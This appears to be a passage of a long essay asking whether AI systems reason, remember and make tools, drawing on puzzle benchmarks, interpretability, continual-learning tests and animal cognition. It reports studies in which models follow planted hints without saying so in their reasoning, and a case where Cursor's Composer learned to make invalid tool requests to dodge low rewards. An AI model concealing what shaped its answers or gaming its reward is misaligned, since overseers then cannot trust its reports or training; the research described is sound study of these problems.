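In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers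 and rearranging stacks of blocks.

To move ten discs, one has to move the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the nine on top of it. So if M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and in general M(n) = 2^n − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing reasoning traces, solved nearly all the puzzles with five discs and almost none with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of those with eight and failed at nine. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On the easiest puzzles, versions of the same models that wrote no traces did as well or better. The traces helped at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles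 both versions scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter traces, though they were well under the length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the model failed at about the same size.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply whose text Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, makes two sound objections to Apple's tests. Each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so the solution for fifteen discs needs some 330,000, but the models could write only 64,000. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet Apple had marked models wrong for not solving those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs and those with six or more pairs, but replied that the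 collapse came well before either limit. The solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first error usually came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short by choice, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain a list that breaks off, but not a wrong move. A better explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets a whole solution of M moves right with probability p^M. The last column below assumes p = 0.99.

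| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at ten a move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

So a sudden collapse in the scores need not mean that the model's skill suddenly collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues found that R1 still failed at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable move, but that move isn't always the right one. A constant error rate can't explain all the results, though. Claude got past move 100 with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. The researchers suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, how reliably a model follows rules depends partly on how familiar the puzzle is, which is a real weakness in its reasoning.

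Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs, and nearly all the answers worked, although he ran few trials. That doesn't show much reasoning either, since such programs are common on the web. When asked why they had not let the models use such tools, Shojaee and colleagues compared the question to a student complaining about having to do integrals by hand in an exam when software gives the answers instantly. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands integration.

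In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the Apple results devastating but granted that many people also fail with eight discs. He argued that we invented computers to be more reliable than people. Reliability is a fair demand to make of a product, but failing to meet it doesn't show that the models don't think, because people who make mistakes with the discs are still thinking. Iman Mirzadeh told Marcus that the Apple team was making a different point, that a model is not working logically if it cannot follow a method it has just been given. This is a better argument, but it is stronger evidence that the models reason unreliably than that they don't reason at all.

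The models in this dispute are from mid-2025 or earlier, so their breaking points are out of date. Even at the time, one reader of Marcus's article reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight discs, and another that a chatbot had managed nine, each apparently in a single try. The strongest later evidence on long, exact reasoning comes from mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proofs in Epoch AI's test could not contain a single invalid step. But Astra had software that pointed out its mistakes, and the Apple team deliberately gave the models it tested no such software. The proofs show what a model can do with a checker, but not how many discs it could move unaided.

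### Whether the trace is the reasoning

The steps a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer, even when the answer is right. One way to check is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for instance that a professor favours answer B. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues (2025) as showing that such hints can change a model's answers even when its written steps never mention them.

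Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to twelve models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. In 11.8% of these, neither the trace nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. Far more often, only the trace mentioned it, so a reader of the answers alone would have missed the hint's influence in more than half the cases.

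The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a similar study, models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time according to one automatic judge and 82.6% according to another.

People also leave things out when they explain their reasoning. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, and explained the choice by its quality. We conclude that they were unaware of something that influenced them, not that they weren't thinking. Similarly, a hint missing from a trace shows that the trace is incomplete, but doesn't show that the trace played no part in producing the answer.

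Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace affects its answer by altering the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a sentence into the trace that tells the model to leave out an expected name. In one version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In another, it was that he was human and the writer hated humans. As the title indicates, what is in the trace affects the answer, but the models don't disclose this.

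But a trace can help without being correct reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some learned from routes alone, and others from routes preceded by the record of a standard search program called A*. Each record lists the squares the program considers and their estimated distance from the goal. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a different maze.

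On new mazes of the kind used in training, the models trained on routes alone found a correct route 10% of the time, and those trained with the right records did so 79.9% of the time. The models trained with the shuffled records found one 83.3% of the time, although none of their traces was a valid search of the maze. On a second type of maze, the models trained with the shuffled records found a correct route 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for those trained with the right records. Reward training then raised the right-record models' score to 89.1% as well, but the share of their correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

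This is consistent with the theorem about written steps, which shows that enough steps *can* carry a computation, not that every helpful trace does. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, which it may use for work unrelated to the token's apparent meaning. However, if the tokens carried no information about the maze, they would add only parallel work, and the model could not use them for a long chain of dependent steps like the cups.

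The result comes mainly from small models trained only on mazes, though the researchers got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a general model with 8 billion parameters. The shuffled records also all had the same orderly format. As the proportion of wrong records rose, accuracy first fell and then recovered. The researchers conclude that consistency mattered more than correctness.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, argues more broadly against reading a trace as showing how the model thinks. Its writers accept that traces improve results, and they do not object to research into how the tokens help the model. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "aha", its developers took this as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that the model has no lasting internal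 state for an insight to change, and that its next pass differs from the last only in having one more token of text as input.

They are right that the word "aha" proves nothing, since people write it all over the web. But their argument doesn't rule out an insight, because a network does a lot of computation within a single pass, and something relevant could happen there before the model writes any word.

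### Steps that the model never writes

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to the network's internal numbers would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to write that token now or later. This let them list the words a model was disposed to use at each layer, including ones it never wrote, and swap one such word for another inside the network.

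One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

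The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the pattern for "ant" simply contained a bit of "6". Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs. This is a short piece of reasoning in the everyday sense, and none of it appears in the text.

The model did other tasks without relying on these unspoken words. Given a passage in Spanish, it named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When the researchers replaced the unspoken word "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these words throughout, a model still wrote fluently and drew many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

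Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information enters a "global workspace" that many processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an everyday example. We can describe and revise a plan to go shopping, while the circuits that adjust our posture work without our noticing. Philosophers call information "access conscious" if we can use it for reasoning, speech and action. Researchers can test for this in a machine. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether having the information also feels like something.

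Seitz argues that people can use conscious thought to steer processes they are not normally aware of, as when athletes use live recordings of their brain activity to learn to change it. He finds nothing above the hardware and software of existing AI that could do the same. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on this argument. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and "orange" and "lemon" appeared in its middle layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then "seven". So an instruction can steer what goes on inside a model while it writes about something else. As Seitz could reply, though, the experiment does not show that the model was aware of the fruits.

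The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and nearly a third of the swaps failed even in the larger models. The researchers also picked out these patterns by their effect on what the model says, so that effect is unsurprising. The patterns' effect on conclusions several steps away is more telling.

### Mitchell and the counting horse

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers still lack good methods for measuring machine cognition. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She wants to study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals.

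Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out answers with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed in his ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been getting correct answers by watching for the tiny movements people made when he reached the right number, a skill nobody had thought to test for.

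Experiments on babies rule out such shortcuts by design. In one that Marcus and colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-olds heard made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern and some in a different one, such as "wo fe fe". They paid more attention to the different pattern. Because every syllable was new, they could not have relied on memory of the sounds.

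The shuffled maze records are a control of the same kind. Without them, readers would probably have attributed the improvement to the correct steps. Failures need controls too. A baby who ignores the new pattern may just be tired, and Apple's river-crossing puzzle with six pairs was impossible to solve with the boat Apple specified.

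## Remembering

Premise (4) also includes the claim that AI systems do not remember. Psychologists divide memory into several kinds, and AI systems come closer to having some of them than others. Working memory holds a little information while a person uses it, such as 17 × 20 = 340 while working out 17 × 24 = 408. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the city where one was born, and episodic memory holds events from a person's own life, such as last night's dinner (both examples are Seitz's). Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle.

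| Kind of memory | Nearest thing in an AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Context window | Holds far more, word for word |
| Semantic | Parameters | Normally fixed once training ends |
| Episodic | Saved conversations and notes that software can search | A written record, outside the model |
| Procedural | Parameters | Practice during use normally changes nothing |

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) make a similar division inside the network. They treat attention, which draws on earlier tokens, as short-term memory, and the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, as long-term memory of what the model learned in training.

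A chatbot's memory is least like human memory when it comes to episodic memory, because people who recall a dinner usually seem to relive some of it. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., whose motorcycle accident in 1981 left him unable to re-experience events from any part of his life. He still knew many facts about himself and the world that he had learned before the accident. A chatbot's notes resemble this factual knowledge. If a file records that the user has a daughter called Mia, the model can use that fact without anything like reliving the conversation in which the user mentioned her.

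### Accessing and reconstructing

Seitz objects that a model only accesses its data stores. People do something different when they remember, but the difference doesn't favour his argument. In the 1910s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story from memory. They shortened it, dropped what made no sense to them and turned canoes into boats. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident in which no broken glass was visible. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 16 of the 50 who had read "smashed into" said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit".

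Psychologists conclude that people rebuild a remembered event from partial traces, general knowledge and later suggestions, and often can't tell which parts they have added. A model without external tools doesn't look facts up in a file either. It produces a fact from parameters that also encode countless others, and it may fill a gap with something plausible, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. But one model could reproduce long passages of *Harry Potter*, and an agent can read its saved notes. In those cases the machine retrieves an exact record, which people can seldom do.

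None of this shows that a model remembers, since a machine could make things up without remembering anything. Seitz can still say that remembering involves becoming aware of the thing remembered. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed a condition that is easier to test. They argued that a person remembers something only if they experienced it and that experience left a trace that helps produce the later recall. A model's knowledge of Canberra does come, through its parameters, from texts it processed in training, but yesterday's conversation left no such trace there.

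### The strongest form of the complaint

A critic can therefore drop the claim about data stores and say instead that a deployed model learns nothing lasting from experience. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its parameters. The article compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

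Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik complained in a March 2026 paper that AI systems don't learn on their own. A toddler adjusts at once when something fails, but when a model fails, engineers have to collect new data and retrain it. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes their proposal to combine learning by watching with learning by acting, and to add a controller that manages both.

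Developers have reasons for keeping the parameters fixed. If every conversation changed them, malicious users could teach the model racism. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that fixed parameters also help people trust a model, because what worked yesterday should work today. Developers also could not simply let the parameters change, because new learning tends to destroy old learning.

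### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with only two parameters, a and b, is enough to show the problem. Its output is

output = a·x + b·y

where x and y are the inputs.

1. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2. Training starts with both parameters at zero and raises them equally until a = 1 and b = 1, which gives the right answer.
2. In task B, x is 1, y is 0 and the output should be 3. The network gives 1, so training has to raise the output. Changing b has no effect, because b is multiplied by zero. Training therefore raises a to 3.
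3. The network now gets task B right. On task A it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

Both rounds of training worked correctly. The second round contained no examples of task A, so no error signal indicated that raising a made the network worse at that task. The network was large enough for both tasks, because a = 3 and b = −1 solves them both. Training that alternates between the two tasks finds those values.

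A single parameter can affect how a language model handles many topics, so a change that helps with one topic may harm others. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 after teaching a small network to add one to various numbers. As the network then learned to add two, it lost the ability to add one.

People forget more gradually. Transformer summarises a common theory in which the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and in largely separate groups of neurons, while the cortex changes more slowly. During sleep, the brain replays recent experiences, which helps move them into longer-term storage.

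The safest way to add knowledge to a model is to train it on the old and new material together, but that takes far more computation than training on the new material alone. If a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and wanted to add a million more, it would have to process about 15 million times as much text as it was adding. It would also have to repeat the later training on good answers and rewards, and test the new model again. Transformer compares this to making a driver retake the whole driving course to learn parallel parking.

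### Ways to learn without forgetting

Replay resembles full retraining but takes less computation. Developers mix the new data with a sample of the old data, or with similar examples that the model generates itself. In the two-parameter network, a few examples of task A during the second round would have pushed b down while a went up. Choosing the sample is difficult because the model may still forget whatever the sample leaves out.

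Another method protects the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains the network to minimise

error on the new task + Σ importance × (change in parameter)²

where the sum runs over all the parameters. In the example, a and b matter equally to task A. If each has an importance of 1 and the error on task B is also squared, training stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The network then gives 2 instead of 3 on task B and 3 instead of 2 on task A. It has forgotten less and learned less. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

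Developers can also freeze the original network and train a small addition to it. The most popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 table contains about 16.8 million parameters, while a typical addition to it might have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Transformer likens LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change the recipes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

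Most agents use a different approach and leave the parameters alone. After a task, the agent adds what it learned to its saved notes, for use when a similar task comes up. The agent can correct or delete its notes, and it can save working procedures as well as facts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts both approaches into one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for everything the system keeps outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the update rule. Primes mark the new values. When an agent only rewrites its notes, θ′ = θ but s′ differs from s, so by this definition the system learns even though the model inside it does not. The objection that looking something up in a notebook isn't remembering fits a single stored fact, but it fits less well when the agent has revised its notes over many tasks and they change how it tackles a new one.

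Google researchers have also designed networks that keep changing while in use. Titans, first published in December 2024, has a small memory module beside a larger core. The module adjusts its own parameters when its prediction of the text is far off, while the core stays frozen. Nested Learning, from 2025, extends the idea from two speeds of change to many. Behrouz and colleagues write that in an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every new token, while the feedforward layers stop changing when training ends. In their experimental model, Hope, some blocks update often and soon lose what they learned, while others update rarely and keep it longer. They argue that the slower blocks can partly restore what the faster ones have lost.

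Google reports that Hope predicted text better than standard transformers and did well at finding details buried in long documents. Behrouz and Mirrokni call it a proof of concept, and Goodhart told IBM that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

### Tests from 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Several groups have since built tests of whether experience makes an agent better at later tasks. A high score is not enough to show this, because a capable model may do well without having learned anything from earlier tasks.

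Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.2 out of 1 without experience and 0.4 with it has a gain of 0.2/0.8, or 25%. One of the six test areas was an unfamiliar database of product reviews that listed prices in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent had to answer 40 questions about it with as few exploratory searches as possible. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so part of what the agent had learned became wrong.

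Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the full history of its earlier work in the context window. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons and was the most expensive of all. The figures only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. A system called Mem0 gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%, practically the same as the 20.1% from plain history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without. Agents often repeated early mistakes despite feedback. In the test on medical studies they learned almost nothing, apparently because of misleading correlations.

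These gains are modest, but they reflect real learning from experience within a run of a few dozen problems. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the parameters.

*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents mysteries to solve by asking up to 20 questions. Each agent first worked through six stories, with fewer and fewer hints, and saw the solution to each. It then faced a seventh story without hints, and the paper compared its score with its score on the same story without the earlier six. Of five models, only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved, from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. With only seven stories in all, the test could easily have missed a small improvement in the other models.

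In another part of the test, a simulated teacher gave the agent an example maths problem, and the agent then had to solve a related one. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing just the answer. It may have reached 94% more by adapting the supplied code than by understanding the method. The 6% partly reflects how little anyone, including a human pupil, can learn about a method from an answer alone.

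*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on one another. In one, an agent lists the bug fixes a chip needs, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapt a fix, check the chip's security and write a notice for customers. The models' parameters stayed frozen, but agents could keep notes from one task to the next. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, did best. It passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments when given a second attempt after feedback, and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks under the same conditions.

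This score measures general competence as well as memory. An agent passes an assignment only if it meets every requirement, and there are about 27 on average. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of the time, however good its memory. Failing one assignment also counts as failing all the later ones in that task. The researchers also gave each of 17 set-ups feedback and a second attempt, which raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may come simply from having another try.

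Researchers are now extending such tests to other work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes one test of whether agents improve over a series of machine-learning experiments, and another in which agents forecast world events from news released in date order.

### A deployed model that changes with use

At least one company does update a deployed model's parameters from use. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described the method for its coding model Composer in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company collects billions of tokens of interactions and turns users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the model's parameters, checks that the new version isn't worse on standard tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.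 Cursor had already used a similar method for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit, and reported that users accepted the new version's suggestions 28% more often.

In a comparison on live users, the retrained Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These improvements are small, and the figures are the company's own. The training also taught the model some bad habits. For example, Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model made an invalid request to use software. The model could therefore avoid a low score on a hard task by making an invalid request, and training reinforced this behavior until the engineers began counting such requests as failures.

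So a deployed model's parameters can change with experience. But Composer's updates pool the reactions of many users, and they are more like improving a skill than remembering an event. A programmer who explained her project to Composer on Monday can't expect the details to be stored in the parameters of Tuesday's version. Cursor's engineers also decide what counts as a reward and when to release an update, whereas a toddler's brain learns without engineers.

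### Henry Molaison

To use the lack of lasting new memories as evidence against intelligence, a critic needs premise (3), that intelligence requires remembering. The best-known test case is Henry Molaison, whom the scientific literature called H.M. until his death in 2008. He had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less severe, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*

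Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957. When a psychologist tested Molaison in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. Yet his IQ was 112 (the average is 100), up from 104 before the operation. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives later scores of 116 at the age of 44 and 112 in his early seventies. He had some trouble with language, so memory may not have been the only thing affected. But hardly anyone would say he wasn't intelligent. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports on four other patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, whose verbal IQ averaged 109.5.

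If intelligence required the ability to form lasting new memories of events, Molaison would have lost his intelligence in surgery. A critic could reply, with some justification, that IQ tests are too short to reveal the loss, since each question takes seconds or minutes and draws on what people already know. One of the four patients was studying for a PhD when he fell ill, and his memory problems forced him to give it up even though his verbal IQ was still 116. A person who can't add to what he knows is much less able to complete a long project, even if he reasons well about whatever is in front of him. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts long-term memory storage as one of several separate abilities.

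Molaison also differed from a language model in ways that limit the comparison. He had lived an ordinary life for 27 years and kept much of what he had learned, though *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he had forgotten some earlier events, including the death of a favourite uncle. He could also still learn some things, such as the layout of his house, which he came to know by walking around it every day. When Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he believed he had never done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that someone explained the task to him every time, so his improvement does not show that a skill can exist without knowledge of facts. Even so, practice left a lasting change in his brain, while a model with frozen parameters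 and no notes keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

His case therefore can't show that something that had never formed a lasting memory could be intelligent. But a language model isn't in that position either, because training permanently changed its parameters and gave it most of the facts and skills it uses. A critic could answer that only living, as he had for 27 years, counts as experience, and that training on text does not. That objection would concern what the model learned from and whether it was aware of anything at the time, rather than its inability to form new memories now.

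## Creating tools

The last ability in premise (3) is creating tools. Biologists who study animals distinguish between using a tool, making one and inventing one.

The best-known definition of tool use comes from a catalogue of animal tools that the biologist Benjamin Beck published in 1980 and revised in 2011 with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup. In the revised version, which *Dog Stick Chewing* quotes, an animal uses a tool when it uses an external object to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of itself, more efficiently. The animal must also hold or directly manipulate the object and be responsible for orienting it properly. A chimpanzee that cracks a nut with a stone clearly qualifies. One that bangs the nut against a fixed rock is a borderline case, and *Robot tool use* describes disagreement over it. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*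 quotes Beck as writing, after 15 years of work on the definition, that he had "not been totally successful".

Robert St Amant and Thomas Horton proposed a definition of tool use that also covers using objects to get or convey information. *Tool manipulation by rats (Rattus norvegicus) according to the position of food* gives their definition as control over a freely manipulable external object, either to interact mechanically with something or to affect the transfer of information between the user and the environment. A gorilla that tests the depth of a pool with a stick fits this definition because it learns about the water through the stick, even though it does nothing useful to the water.

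Making a tool means changing an object so that it works as a tool or works better as one, as when a chimpanzee strips the leaves from a twig. Inventing a tool is rarer. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* counts manufacture as innovative when an animal makes a known tool from a new material, alters a known tool for a new purpose, or devises a completely new type of tool, provided the behaviour is outside its usual repertoire. A blacksmith who forges a hammer to a familiar pattern, for example, makes a tool but doesn't invent one.

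Read literally, these definitions exclude computer programs, because nobody can hold one. But they also exclude a spreadsheet that an accountant builds for her monthly reports. If her spreadsheet is a tool, so is a program that an AI system writes to use in a further task.

### Man the toolmaker

In 1949 the anthropologist Kenneth Oakley published a short book called *Man the Tool-Maker*, and many scientists of the time shared the view in its title. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, push stems into termite mounds and eat the termites that clung to the stems. Sometimes they first stripped the leaves off a twig. When she told Louis Leakey, the palaeontologist who had sent her there, he replied that scientists would now have to redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human.

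They mostly redefined "man". Later writers have tried to distinguish humans by how many tools we have and how we get them. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* notes, for example, that people make almost all of their tools, whereas toolmaking is unusual in other species.

Premise (3) is about what intelligence requires. Critics can reasonably revise the toolmaking criterion if they are asking what only humans do. But if they raise the requirement for intelligence whenever an animal or a machine meets it, "intelligent" comes to mean "human", and the conclusion that AI systems are not intelligent means only that they are not human. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance which kind of toolmaking is necessary and why. The obvious candidate is invention, since an animal might make a familiar tool by instinct or habit.

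### Betty's hook

In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik tested two captive New Caledonian crows at Oxford. They gave the birds a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. According to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, the male flew off with the hook, and the female, Betty, then bent the straight wire into a hook and got the food with it. The researchers repeated the task with only straight wire. Of ten successful retrievals, Betty made nine with wire she had bent, and the male made one with wire that was still straight.

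Researchers knew that crows of this species made hooks in the wild, but nobody had seen them do it by bending, so Betty seemed to have invented a method for an unfamiliar material. Later fieldwork made this much less certain. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten deliberately bent the shafts. Most held the stick under a foot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it into a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done. Plant stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants. The same vigorous movement turns soft wire into a pronounced hook.

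Betty was born in the wild, and she may simply have done to the wire what her species does to twigs. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood the task. In later tests with aluminium strips, she bent straight ones and reduced the bend in U-shaped ones, which a fixed habit of bending would not easily explain. But the researchers point out that the 2002 experiment lacked a simple control task in which the wire did not need bending. If Betty had bent it anyway, her hooks would have been much weaker evidence of insight. Rutz and colleagues now regard rooks as the better case, because captive rooks have bent wire into hooks and wild rooks don't seem to use tools to find food.

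### Children and the pipe cleaner

In 2011, the psychologist Sarah Beck and her colleagues gave British children Betty's problem, with a sticker in the bucket and a pipe cleaner instead of wire. Children aged four to seven picked the hook when they could choose between ready-made tools. But three- to five-year-olds who had only a straight pipe cleaner consistently failed to bend it into a hook. The youngest children made a hook easily after an adult showed them how.

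*Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* describes a later version in which the children first practised bending pipe cleaners around a pen, so they knew that the material would bend. They then had one minute to get the sticker before the experimenter demonstrated a hook. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that 67 of 208 French and Serbian children (32%) made a working hook without help. The older children did much better. Even at eight, only about half of children succeed, according to *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge*, and their ability keeps improving until 16 or 17. Bushman children also rarely invent the hook before the age of eight, so the difficulty is not limited to children who grow up with shop-bought toys.

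Most five-year-olds can't invent a hook in this task, but they can talk, count and work out what other people want, so inventing one can't be necessary for intelligence. Success is also ambiguous. Betty's case shows that a subject might bend the wire through insight or by following a routine. To tell which, researchers need to know what the subject could already do before the test.

This is especially difficult with language models. Biologists for years missed part of the crow's repertoire, which consists of its instincts and whatever it has learned. A model's repertoire includes what it learned from an enormous number of human-written programs. When a model writes a tool for searching files, it has almost certainly trained on many similar tools.

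### Writing, testing and saving a program

An agent creates a software tool by writing a program for a kind of task, running it on examples, correcting the errors and saving the result with a note on how to use it. When a similar task comes up, the agent runs the saved program instead of working everything out again.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, had one model make tools and another use them. The stronger model, GPT-4, saw three solved examples of a task, wrote a program for it, and checked the program on three more. For a task that gave clues about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a program that tries all 120 possible orders and returns the one that fits. The cheaper GPT-3.5 then only had to turn each new question into a form the program could read. The pair did about as well as GPT-4 using its own tools, at a much lower cost. The researchers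 had chosen the six types of task and supplied the solved examples.

*Voyager* (2023) let an agent playing the video game Minecraft build up a library of programs. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, one part of the system chose the next task based on what the agent was carrying and what was around it, another wrote code for the task, and a third checked whether the code had worked. The agent stored successful programs in the library and could combine them in later ones. In a new Minecraft world, it used the library to solve unfamiliar tasks. People did not pick each task, but they had set the general aim of exploring as much as possible, and the agent relied on a ready-made programming interface to control its character.

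### Tools made in the middle of a job

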